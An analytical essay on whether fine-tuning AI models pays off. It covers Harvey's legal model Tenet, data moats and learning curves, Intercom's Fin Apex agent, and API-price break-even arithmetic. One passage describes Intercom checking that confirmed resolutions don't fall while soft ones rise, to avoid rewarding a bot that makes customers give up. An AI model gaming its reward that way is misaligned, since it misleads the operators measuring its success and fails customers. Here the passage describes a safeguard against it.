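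Smaller models improved too. In Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, Qwen3.5-9B went from meeting 42.5% of the criteria to 63.0% after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Although the LAB rubric was the only reward, the model also cut its keyword searches by 67% and began to read documents in full, as Claude and GPT-5.5 already did. Harvey and Baseten then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the public tasks until it scored in the same range as the closed models. Pereyra adds in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that Harvey worked with the start-up Trajectory to train Nvidia's Nemotron models.

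Tenet was a much bigger effort. Harvey built it by training a rank-64 LoRA add-on to Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks. In each step the model attempted eight tasks eight times each, and another model graded every attempt against the rubric, with a bonus for perfect ones. If the 150 or so chips ran continuously for two months, training took about 220,000 GPU-hours. At the $5 an hour that Thomson Reuters used to value its own run, Tenet's training would cost about $1.1 million, which a funded competitor could afford.

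Tenet costs almost the same per LAB task as Kimi K3 ($5.92 against $5.62). The companion set of contract tasks has only 50 test tasks, so the 2-point gain there is one task. Tenet also improved on two tests by other companies that Harvey kept out of training. Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on Mercor's corporate-law tasks and from 49.3% to 55.5% on Crosby's contract negotiations.

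More than half of the first of those gains came from the harness, the software around the model. The 58.8% is Mercor's own published score for Kimi K3. In the appendix to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, Kimi K3 scores 67.5% on the same tasks when it runs in Harvey's harness without fine-tuning. The harness therefore accounts for 8.7 points of the gain and the fine-tuning for 6.5. Harvey's LAB comparison has a milder version of the same problem, because Vals AI ran the untuned Kimi K3 in a somewhat different setup.

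Training barely changed scores on tests of legal knowledge. On the hard part of Scale AI's set of professional questions, Tenet met 36.8% of the criteria and Kimi K3 met 36.0%, which Harvey says is not a significant difference. The training taught the model to work through a client's file and produce a complete document, but it did not teach the model much law.

### Making the data without the clients

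The most useful fact about Tenet for a competitor is that Harvey trained it without customer data. Pereyra says that Harvey can't train on its customers' files, which are privileged, and that law firms would not show Harvey their files until it had proved that training worked. Harvey's lawyers instead listed problems, such as a missing contract or two agreements that contradict each other, and had an AI model generate documents containing them. Outside experts made the documents more realistic. The grader then only had to check whether the model in training found those problems.

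This method can produce very large tasks. In Harvey's set for due diligence (the review of a company's contracts before a buyer acquires it), one task can involve 80 million tokens of documents. None of the models and agents Harvey first tried met more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% in a harness that let it hand parts of the reading to sub-agents, and 60.1% after training on its own most thorough attempts. The training improved the score far more than the harness did, although Harvey calls the results early.

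A competitor with good lawyers could do all this. Every team in the table was working with Harvey, so their success doesn't prove that a company working without Harvey would do as well. But Thomson Reuters, which competes with Harvey, raised its own model's score on LAB by 15 points as part of its wider training. Pereyra also says that hosted training services let more people do this work, because a company no longer has to build the training software itself. If he is right, the shortage of training skill that Neely described is already easing.

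Some of Harvey's gains depend on things it did not release. With Applied Compute, it trained GLM-5.2 to answer questions about thousands of documents at a time, inside the software its customers use. The tuned model beat the strongest rivals by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. Harvey credits these gains to training inside the product. A competitor can't train inside Harvey's product, but it probably has its own, and training inside that would be more useful to it.

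### Gains without training

A competitor may not need to train anything. In the last row of the table, GLM-5.1 does the work and can query Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when it is unsure, usually while checking a draft. It averaged less than one query per task. The pair fully passed 18 of 100 tasks for $368, while Opus alone passed 14 for $954 and GLM-5.1 alone passed 12 for $121. The gap between 18 and 14 is too small to show that the pair is better than Opus, but the pair clearly cost less. The competitor would still depend on Anthropic for the hard cases.

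Better note-taking helped closed models much more than it helped an untuned small model. Harvey and Baseten had models write a memo after every few documents and continue from the memo instead of the full history. This raised the all-pass rate 2.6-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7-fold for GPT-5.5. The untuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen gained hardly anything because its memos left out important facts, and it needed training before it could use the same software well. So a company that fine-tunes a small model may be spending part of its effort teaching it things that a closed model can do with the right software.

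### "We Have No Moat"

The best-known argument that AI models are easy to copy is "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a memo by a Google engineer that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. The engineer expected Google and OpenAI to lose ground to people working on freely available models. The weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked in March, and within weeks volunteers had used them to build chatbots that seemed close to ChatGPT in quality. The fine-tuning method LoRA had cut the cost of doing this to around $100. The engineer argued that many small, cheap improvements would build on one another and outpace a few giant training runs, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

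The memo was wrong about quality. Gudibande and colleagues showed that the chatbots released that spring had copied ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. More than three years later, the best open-weight model still trails the frontier by 93 days on Raschka's index. The memo has also been wrong about customers so far. Harvey has its own tuned model and an incentive to cut its bill, but it was still buying 13 trillion tokens a month this summer.

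Cheap improvements also haven't built up in the way the engineer expected. They accumulate on one base model, but a LoRA add-on is useless on the next one, and Harvey changed base models within two months. The open-weight models that now come closest to the frontier were produced by large companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba rather than by volunteers, perhaps helped a good deal by training on closed models' answers.

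The memo is more convincing as a warning about how long a lead lasts. A three-month gap is real, but the leader has to keep spending to maintain it. The argument applies at least as strongly to companies that fine-tune. If a $100 add-on could threaten Google, a competitor's $100 add-on could threaten the company that made the first one. Low training costs help a company build a specialised model, but they also make it harder to remain the only company with one.

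### What a copier still lacks

Harvey seems to have reached a similar view of its own training data. It published over a thousand tasks with their rubrics, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought they kept competitors away. Pereyra acknowledges that AI labs can use the public tasks to improve their models, and says Harvey was already sharing data with them. He says the valuable data is the private record of how each law firm works, which Harvey wants to help firms train on. He also says that in earlier years the next general model quickly matched whatever a company had gained from fine-tuning, and that stronger open-weight models have only now made fine-tuning worthwhile.

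This evidence suggests that format, working habits and anything a model can learn from public documents are easy to copy. Labels that record a firm's private judgement are harder to copy, but how much harder depends on who can use the model. Suppose Bridgewater sold access to its document-sorting model. A rival fund could send it 5,000 headlines and get back 5,000 labels, about 85% of which would match the investors' own choices, and so acquire most of their judgement at little cost. Bridgewater's model is safe from this as long as the fund keeps it for its own use. A company that sells its model's answers can rely only on its contracts and its ability to notice unusual customers.

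Private facts are safer because a competitor has to know what to ask, but they can still leak. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a model can recite its training data, anyone who trains on its outputs will also receive some of that data. The risk is greatest when the weights are public, because a competitor can then query the model without limits or monitoring.

Harvey's synthetic tasks also don't match what lawyers ask the product to do, a problem Pereyra calls the biggest open question about the company's datasets. A model can do well on an invented due-diligence file and then handle a simple email badly, and Harvey can't look at its customers' work to correct the mismatch. A rival legal-software company would have the same problem, so real client files give neither company an edge. The law firms hold those files, and a firm that gets its clients' consent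 could train on material that neither Harvey nor another law firm can reproduce.

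## Does private data keep adding value as it accumulates?

A law firm whose clients let it train on decades of their files has data that no rival can reproduce, but the last ten thousand files will probably improve a model less than the first ten thousand did. How quickly the value of new data falls depends on the task. If it falls slowly, a company that starts early can stay ahead by collecting more, but if it falls quickly, a latecomer can do nearly as well with a modest amount.

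### Errors against examples

On many tasks a model's error rate falls with the number of training examples roughly according to a power law:

error = a × n^(−b)

Suppose a model's error follows a·n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and b determines how fast the error falls. If b is 0.2, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, whatever the starting point. A model that gets 10% of new documents wrong after training on 10,000 labelled ones would then get about 6.3% wrong after training on 100,000.

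| Training documents | Error | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0% | |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 3.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000,000 | 2.5% | 1.5 points |

The first 90,000 extra documents cut error by 3.7 points and the next 900,000 cut it by 2.3, so a document in the second batch reduces error, on average, about a sixteenth as much as one in the first. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

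On this curve, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's data always makes 58% more mistakes. But the gap in error rates shrinks from 3.7 percentage points when the leader has 100,000 documents to 1.5 when it has ten million, so the curve can be cited both for and against a lasting advantage.

If error falls in proportion to n^-b, where n is the number of training examples, a company can estimate b for its own task by training once on half its data and once on all of it. The ratio of the two error rates is 2^b, so errors of 11.5% and 10% give a b of about 0.2. Real learning curves also flatten out. If the company's analysts label the same document differently 5% of the time, more of their labels won't bring the measured error much below 5%.

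### The feedback loop

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that a successful product collects its own data. Usage shows which answers worked, the company trains on that record, and the better product attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020) call this data-enabled learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. Their example is Google Maps, where more drivers improve the traffic predictions and better predictions attract more drivers.

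If the loop works, a company's future supply of data matters more than the archive it already has. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) makes this argument about Google's search monopoly: market power increasingly comes from control over how firms will generate and get access to new data. On that view, Bridgewater's finished set of labels protects it less than investors who keep reading and judging documents every day.

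### "The Empty Promise of Data Moats"

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, Casado and Lauten (2019), two investors at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, criticize the loop and distinguish it from a network effect. A telephone becomes more useful with each new subscriber because subscribers call each other, whereas Netflix's viewers never interact, so extra viewers only improve its predictions, by smaller and smaller amounts. New data also gets more expensive, because a company collects the common cases first and then has to search for, clean and label rarer ones.

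Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs studied the questions people asked a customer support chatbot. Simple ones such as "Where is my package?" came up constantly, but customers asked many others only once. As the collection of questions grew, it covered a larger share of incoming ones until coverage levelled off at about 40%, after which more data brought no advantage.

Support software has since gone well past 40%. Fin, a customer-service agent that Intercom launched in 2023, now resolves about three-quarters of the conversations it handles. The two figures measure different things, but the 40% ceiling seems to have been a limit of bots that matched each question to one they had already collected. A language model can read a help page and answer a question that nobody has asked before. The improvement came from this new technique, much of which is available to every competitor through an API,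 rather than from more transcripts.

Casado and Lauten accept that data can protect a company when few sources exist or when the sources will deal with only one supplier. They name Equifax and LexisNexis as firms that restricted data has kept dominant for decades. Their firm, a16z, later built an investment case on such exceptions. *Fruits of the Walled Garden* recommends that start-ups look for data that is proprietary, regulated and constantly updated, with vLex in law and OpenEvidence in medicine as models. In this argument, exclusive access protects the company, so no feedback loop is needed.

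### When the loop protects the leader

Hagiu and Wright's paper turns the dispute into a calculation. An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers year after year. Each product is worth a basic amount s, plus an amount f(N) that grows with the number of years N in which the firm has won the customers and learned from them, up to a limit. Either firm can sell below cost now to gain data for later. The entrant wins if its basic product is better by at least

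Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over future years j of δʲ × [f_incumbent(j) − f_entrant(j)]

where f(j) is what each firm's data would add in year j if it won every year from now on, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to next year's money relative to this year's.

Suppose each year of data adds $1 to the value of the product, up to $3. The incumbent is already at $3 and the entrant starts at zero. With δ = 0.9, the differences in the first three years are $3, $2 and $1, then nothing, so

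Δ = 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1) = $0.56

An entrant that is $3 behind on data needs a basic product only 56 cents better, as long as it can afford to lose money while it catches up. If investors are impatient, with δ = 0.5, the product needs to be about $2.13 better. The incumbent's protection depends on the size of its lead, how long learning continues, and how patient its rivals' investors are. Two firms with the same learning curve also draw closer as both near the top of it, and an entrant with a steeper curve can overtake an incumbent that has more data.

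The calculation assumes that everyone buys from one firm at a time and that both firms know each other's curves, so it suggests a direction but isn't a forecast. Hagiu and Wright write in *Is knowledge power?*, a shorter article for the consultancy Oxera, that customer data builds a strong position only if the value it adds is high and lasting, the data is proprietary with few substitutes, and rivals can't easily copy the improvements.

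More data soon stops adding value for smart thermostats, which learn a household's habits within days, and Nest, which was first, now has strong competitors. Driver-assistance systems benefit from more data for longer. A warning system that is right 90% of the time is nearly useless, and the last few points of accuracy depend on data about rare events such as dust storms. Errors fall more slowly at that stage, but each improvement has more commercial value. The same would be true of a fine-tuned model that has to be almost always right, for instance about drug doses.

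The value of accumulated data also depends on whose product it improves. With "within-user" learning, a customer's history improves the product only for that customer, which makes it harder to leave but does nothing to win new customers. With "across-user" learning, each customer's data improves the product for everyone. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the leading firm earns higher profits under across-user learning, and they expect products that combine the two to be the easiest to defend. A model that Harvey trains for a single law firm would learn only within that firm. Customer-service software can learn both ways if its customers agree.

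### More searches, better results

Economists have measured the data feedback loop most carefully in web search, where each click shows which result a user preferred. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm with different amounts of past search data, and people rated the results without knowing which engine had produced them. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries but hardly changed those for popular ones. Cliqz was already about as good as Google on popular queries, but Google was well ahead on rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic.

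Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Microsoft's logs to track how often users clicked the top result for 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing, as searches for each term accumulated over a year. They counted only the changes that came from Bing reordering its results. Each doubling of past searches raised the click rate by about half a percentage point. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

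That is a small gain from roughly nine times as much data, and it would win few customers. When Allcott and colleagues simulated a rule forcing Google to share its data, Google's share of American desktop searches stayed at 88.9%, since most people would never find out that Bing had improved. They call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions.

The two studies mostly agree. Cliqz was tiny, so extra data improved it quickly, while Bing already had so much data that more helped less. Both engines' gains came from queries they had seldom seen. A company with private data should likewise expect its fifth example of a rare case to help a good deal more than its ten-thousandth example of a common one, which would add almost nothing.

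### Fin Apex

Intercom's customer-service agent is the clearest commercial test of the loop for language models. Fin reads a business's help pages, answers its customers' questions and passes on to staff what it can't settle. The company charges $0.99 for each issue Fin resolves, so it records outcomes as a matter of course. (It has since taken the product's name, and Salesforce bought it in September 2026.)

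For two years the company chose not to fine-tune. Its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, told the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that in early live tests, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models did no better than improved prompts on the next frontier model. He changed his mind as open-weight models improved and API models became about as intelligent as the job requires. The company then wanted finer control over the agent's behaviour, such as when it should bring in a human.

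Using customer outcomes in training takes an extra step, because the process can't wait for real customers to react. Intercom trained a separate "resolution model" to predict whether an answer would settle the customer's question. Its prediction was one part of the reward in reinforcement learning, along with scores for length and formatting and evaluations by other models.

In March 2026 the company launched Apex 1.0. It declined to name the open-weight model it had built Apex on, which has hundreds of billions of parameters. VentureBeat reported the company's figures for the share of issues each model resolved.

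| Model | Resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved per 1,000 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 269 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 289 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 289 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 304 |

Raising the resolution rate two points, from 71.1% to 73.1%, means 20 fewer customers in every thousand need a person, which cuts unresolved cases by 6.9%. It also adds 2.8% to paid resolutions. Fin's revenue was then approaching $100 million a year, so the lead was worth something under $3 million a year. That would be a small return on a 60-person AI group if accuracy were the only benefit.

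Fin's own announcement, *The age of vertical models is here*, reports a more striking gain at one large gaming customer, where the resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, leaving 22% fewer conversations unresolved. But Fin had been running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, so part of that gain would have come from any upgrade.

Reid explained that the company counts an issue as "resolved" in two cases. It is a soft resolution when the customer simply leaves after an answer, and a hard resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped. Hard resolutions run at 30% to 40% of the soft ones, so most of these customers left without confirming that the answer helped. To avoid rewarding a bot that makes customers give up, the team checks in live trials that hard resolutions don't fall when soft ones rise. Those trials have also shown that slower answers resolve more issues,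 perhaps because customers think the bot has worked harder. Apex answers 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest rival, so on that evidence its speed should have slightly lowered its resolution rate.

Nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison. It also published no score for the untuned base model, so the tuning gain is unknown.

### Where Fin's earlier gains came from

Fin resolved 23% of issues at launch and averaged 67% by March 2026. Reid attributes the "vast majority" of the rise to the parts around the main model, which include one that rewrites the customer's question in a standard form, one that searches the help pages, and a reranker that orders the search results. A 2-point lead from tuning the main model is small compared with the 44-point rise.

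Intercom's private data was still important. Its search model learned from customers confirming that an article had solved their problem. Its reranker, built on a small open model called ModernBERT, trained on a large amount of the same kind of data. It beat the best commercial reranker Intercom had found, even for businesses whose data it had not trained on. This is the across-user learning that Hagiu and Wright describe. A company could get all of that learning while renting its main model from OpenAI or Anthropic, as Intercom did for three years.

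Later in 2026 the company replaced Apex 1.0 with Apex 2.0. Fin reports that, in relative terms, the new model gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements). Apex 2.0 combines a stronger base model with new training data, so these gains don't show how much the accumulated data added. The company was, however, able to move its method to a new base within months. Apex for Procedures, a sister model for requests that take several steps, got 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5. For ordinary questions the company compares Apex 2.0 only with Apex 1.0, so its current lead over the best rented models is unclear.

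Reid acknowledged diminishing returns. He guessed that it might take ten times the data to double performance. If doubling performance means halving the errors, b is about 0.3. In his experience, tens of millions of data points are enough to get most of the benefit, and billions are unnecessary. In its announcement, the company credits "billions" of customer-service data points for a result it says rivals can't replicate, and estimates its head start at a year or more. Reid's figure fits the one-year estimate better than the claim about billions.

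### Customers who say no

The company doesn't own most of the conversations its agent handles. It asked its customers for permission to train on them, let them opt out, and removes identifying details before training. It also excludes everyone whose data is stored in its European or Australian systems, and American customers with a business associate agreement, the contract that health-privacy law requires before a supplier may handle patients' records.

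These exclusions matter because they aren't random. American health providers are missing almost entirely, and their patients ask questions that shoe shops never receive, so the data is short of rare cases, where more of it would help most. With b at 0.2, losing a random fifth of the data would raise a 10% error rate only to about 10.5%.

The loop also depends on customers' goodwill, because a business that refuses to share its data still gets the improved model. Reid sees little downside for a customer whose support chats help train a reranker, and he is probably right when the chats are about parcels. Lawyers are harder to persuade, which is why Harvey trained Tenet without its customers' files.

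### Data that goes stale

A support transcript about last year's returns policy can teach a model the wrong answer. Reid says that customer service changes from month to month, though not from day to day. If a company collects m new examples a year and a share d of its stock goes out of date each year, the useful stock stops growing at about

useful stock = m ÷ d

If a company collects a million new examples a year and half of its existing examples go out of date each year, it will never have more than two million useful examples, however long it operates.

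Suppose an incumbent and an entrant each collect 1 million examples a year, and the incumbent started ten years earlier. If no data expires, then three years after the entrant starts, the incumbent has 13 million examples and the entrant has 3 million. With b at 0.2, the entrant makes 34% more mistakes than the incumbent. If half the data expires each year, the incumbent has 2 million useful examples and the entrant has 1.75 million, so the entrant makes under 3% more mistakes.

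Old data keeps its value when the facts or habits it describes change slowly. A court opinion from 1980 may still be good law. Thomson Reuters has trained on less than a tenth of its archive, so it can still attempt a tenfold increase like the one in the table above. Records of what a fund's investors found interesting in 2022 probably lose value faster.

### Buying or making a substitute

A competitor may not need the same data if it can teach a model the same thing another way. Synthetic data is the cheapest option. Casado and Lauten describe an automation start-up whose handful of engineers generated their own training examples and beat two huge incumbents that had been collecting data for decades, because the incumbents' data didn't suit the problem. Not all developers trust synthetic data. Microsoft AI (2026) kept model-written text out of the pretraining of its MAI-Thinking-1 model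 and didn't distil other companies' models. But that decision was about building a general model from scratch, and the evidence for synthetic data is good on narrow tasks such as due diligence, for which Harvey invented files.

Paid experts can supply judgement directly. In *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report that fewer than 1,000 expert-made examples nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a test of professional office work and tripled the share of corporate-law tasks it completed. They work for Mercor, which sells such data. They say the gains were still almost linear and that more data would probably bring further gains. However, their chart appears to show the score during training, which is weaker evidence than results from retraining on a larger dataset.

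In September Mercor (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3.5-397B's success rate on the same test from 16.1% to 27.3%, and published the training script and weights. The model still fails most tasks, but any competitor can now start from it. This is a serious threat to a company whose private data consists of expert labels, because a rival can hire people of similar skill and, like Bridgewater, send them only the contested examples. The rival can't, however, buy labels that match the judgment of a particular firm's investors.

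Companies can also buy archives. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that open and commercial data markets already give developers of generative AI the training data they need. This argument is more convincing for general models than for specialised ones. Hagiu and Wright give the example of VAAK, a Tokyo start-up that trained shoplifting detection on 100,000 hours of shop video. Many other start-ups could get similar footage, so collecting it gives VAAK little protection. Westlaw's editorial notes are harder to get, because Thomson Reuters has no reason to license them to a competitor.

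Records of what happened after a product gave its answer are the hardest data to replace. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a scheduling assistant unrelated to Elon Musk's company, on why Google's vast store of emails and calendars didn't worry him. None of it included people's replies to meetings proposed by a software agent, so anyone who wanted that data had to deploy an agent to collect it. Fin's resolution data also has to be collected this way, but Decagon, Sierra and other rivals have deployed agents too. A competitor handling a million conversations a week would collect 20 million in about five months, which is in the range Reid says is enough.

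## When is running your own model cheaper than calling an API?

A small model that only matches an API model can still be worth training if it does the same work for less. Each request then costs a fraction of the API price, but the company has to pay up front to build the model and then every month to maintain it.

### The break-even formula

months to recover the cost = build cost ÷ (monthly volume × saving per request − monthly upkeep)

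Suppose an insurer processes 10 million documents a month. An API costs $0.01 per document, while the insurer's own model would cost $0.001 per document to run, plus $300,000 to build and $30,000 a month to maintain. The insurer would save $90,000 a month on processing, or $60,000 after maintenance, and recover the building cost in five months.

If the API supplier halves its price, the monthly saving on requests drops to $40,000. Upkeep still takes $30,000 of that, so recovering the upfront cost takes 30 months, six times as long as at the original price. An insurer with 1 million documents a month never recovers the cost even at the original price, because it saves only $9,000 a month on requests, which is less than the upkeep. The volume needed to cover upkeep is the monthly upkeep divided by the saving per request, or about 3.3 million documents a month at the original price and 7.5 million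 at half that price.

### Intercom's summariser

Before Intercom's agent Fin searches a business's help pages, it condenses the customer's messages into one question. GPT-4.1 used to do this with a prompt that had grown to more than 5,000 tokens of instructions, including over 80 examples and 17 categories of message that contain no question, such as "Thanks". In an interview with Bronsdon (2026), *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, Fergal Reid guessed that this task cost about $250,000 a month and said that switching to a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters saved almost all of it.

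Intercom described the work in more detail in September 2025. ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on a million examples labelled by the old GPT system, decides whether the customer has raised an issue. If so, the Qwen model, which Intercom trained with LoRA on 60,000 anonymised samples, writes the summary. Before launch, Intercom tested how often Fin could then give an answer.

| Model writing the summary | Answer rate |
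|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned only on issues that customers confirmed as resolved | 36.4% |

Models with 8 billion parameters reached only 51% and 55%. The version in the last row was trained only on clear conversations, so it wrote nothing when a conversation was ambiguous. A company that chose its training data carelessly could easily have concluded that small models can't do this job.

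In live trials, the classifier cut Fin's cost per transaction by 5% and its answer rate by 0.5 points. The summariser then cut the cost by a further 12.5% and the answer rate by 0.1 points. A 12.5% cut saves $250,000 a month only if Fin cost about $2 million a month to run, which is possible given its revenue. But the first version handled only English, about 80% of the traffic, so either Intercom extended it later or the saving was nearer $200,000. Even a saving of $200,000 a month would have covered a $300,000 project within two months.

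A company with the same bill today could cut it more easily by switching to a newer API model. UsagePricing, a site that tracks API prices, listed GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens in March 2026. OpenAI now recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 and $0.50. At those prices, the same tokens would cost between $12,500 and $15,600 a month. Nobody has published a test of Luna on Intercom's task, but if it proved good enough, a new entrant could save at most about $15,000 a month by training its own model, and one engineer's salary would use that up.

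### The cheapest model that does the job

The choice of comparison matters a lot for the same hypothetical insurer. Suppose each of its 10 million monthly documents takes 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, and its own model still costs $0.001 per document. That cost is realistic, since Vercel's *Thinking Machines models* lists the cheaper of two hosted open-weight models at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, or about $0.001 for a document of this length.

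The table uses OpenAI's prices and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices. For Google, it uses the rate that applies from 1 December, as listed in Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026).

| Rented model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly API bill | Months to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $280,000 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $140,000 | 3 |
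| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $70,000 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $35,000 | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3,500 | Never |

The insurer would lose money on every document by running a fine-tuned model instead of calling Luna, even if upkeep were free, although fine-tuning looks like an easy decision when compared with a flagship model. OpenAI can probably charge so little for Luna partly because it fills its machines with requests from many customers, which no single insurer can do.

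So the insurer should first run a few thousand labelled documents through Luna and Terra to see whether either is accurate enough. It would need those labels to test its own model anyway. Bridgewater's 13.8-fold saving per task looks less impressive since Luna's list price is 25 to 30 times lower than the March price of GPT-5.4, one of the models the fund tested. But the fund trained its own model because the API models were not accurate enough, and a cheaper one probably isn't either.

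A company can use both its own model and an API. Fireworks AI paired GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus and sent only the hard questions to the API. Reid says moving even 30% to 50% of Fin's tokens to its own lighter model improves margins and speed.

### How fast API prices fall

The price of OpenAI's cheapest current model fell at least tenfold in three months. GPT-6 Luna's predecessor cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when OpenAI announced it on 26 June 2026. OpenAI cut those prices by 80% on 30 July and released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 on 22 September. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists these cuts and several by Anthropic, and sees no loss of quality. Competition was part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf notes that, on OpenAI's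 own chart, GPT-6 Luna's predecessor would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the July cut. Open-weight models let a company run its own model instead of calling an API, but they also push API prices down, which reduces the savings from switching.

Longer-run estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, but warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not continue. The estimates differ mainly because Du tracks classes of models, which get much better each year, while Epoch AI holds performance fixed. A company whose summaries only need to stay as good as they are can move to a cheaper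 class as models improve, so the price of its options falls at a rate closer to Epoch AI's.

The formula assumes a constant API price. If the price instead halves every h months, the insurer's net saving in month t is

net saving = 10,000,000 × (0.01 × 2^(−t/h) − 0.001) − 30,000

The saving from running its own model shrinks every month and eventually reaches zero, at which point the insurer should go back to the API. The table shows the total savings up to that point.

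| API price, starting at $0.01 per document | When the saving ends | Total saved by then | When the insurer recovers $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Never | No limit | Month 5 |
| Halves every 13 months (Du, economy models) | Month 17 | $445,000 | Month 7 |
| Falls 9-fold a year (Epoch AI's slowest case) | Month 5 | $128,000 | Never |

The insurer's own costs might fall too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) counts any fall in open-weight models' prices beyond the fall in hardware prices as progress in algorithms. The insurer benefits from better hardware when it rents newer chips, but it gets much of the algorithmic progress only by moving to a newer base model, which means training again.

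API prices also go up. Tunguz (2026), an investor, complained in May that Google's AI was tripling in price each year. Gemini 4 Argon was due to double in price on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended, with Gemini 3.8 Flash to follow on 1 January. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 price cuts and 123 rises in a month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, while 83% of models kept the same price. Running costs moved against in-house models that month. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price customers paid fell 39% from October while the cost of renting GPUs rose. That average can fall without price cuts, because customers also switch to cheaper models.

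Some of the lowest prices may have little further to fall. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) cites an industry insider as saying that DeepSeek was charging close to the cost of electricity. A company that expects prices to rise has a better case for training its own model, because a working model limits what a supplier can charge it. I would still count on prices falling, because a company that trains a model expecting them to rise loses its whole investment if it is wrong, while one that waits can train later on a better base model.

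### What upkeep includes

Computing is usually the smallest part of the cost of fine-tuning. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists Thinking Machines' July price for training Qwen3-8B as $0.44 per million tokens. At that price, training on 60,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, three times over, costs about $160. Even a project that needed a hundred such runs would spend more on staff than on computing. Thomson's final training run similarly took about 1% of its budget.

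The monthly costs are harder to foresee. Somebody has to run the test set after every change and add to it when customers start sending new kinds of documents, some of which experts have to label. Engineers have to keep the model running at night and investigate when answers get worse. API customers need tests and engineers too, so a fair comparison counts only the extra work of running your own model.

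The cost of serving capacity is easy to underestimate because a company with its own machines pays for them even when they are idle, while an API customer pays only for the tokens it uses. If the insurer needs enough chips for its busiest hour, when traffic is five times the average, each document costs about $0.005 instead of $0.001, and the payback time rises from 5 months to 15. Work that can wait until night, such as sorting an archive, avoids most of this extra cost.

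Whether a saving lasts depends on the cost of retraining. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* compares a tuned model to a fork, a private copy of somebody else's software with changes that the owner must reapply after every update. When a better base model appears, the company can retrain on it, keep the old model, or prompt the new one without tuning. The article recommends comparing the old tuned model with the new prompted one. The company should stop tuning once the tuned model's lead is worth less than the upkeep.

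The article adds 15% to 30% to direct training costs for infrastructure and operations, citing only "industry estimates". That seems far too low when training costs a few hundred dollars. A more cautious allowance for the insurer would be $100,000 every six months to retrain, test and release a new version. That raises upkeep by about $16,700 a month and lengthens the payback from five months to seven. Intercom plans to switch base models over time, a spokesperson told VentureBeat, so it expects to pay for this work regularly.

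### OpenAI's shutdown

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers in August 2024. In a 2025 guide for businesses, it compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. On 7 May 2026 it told customers it was closing the fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
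| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
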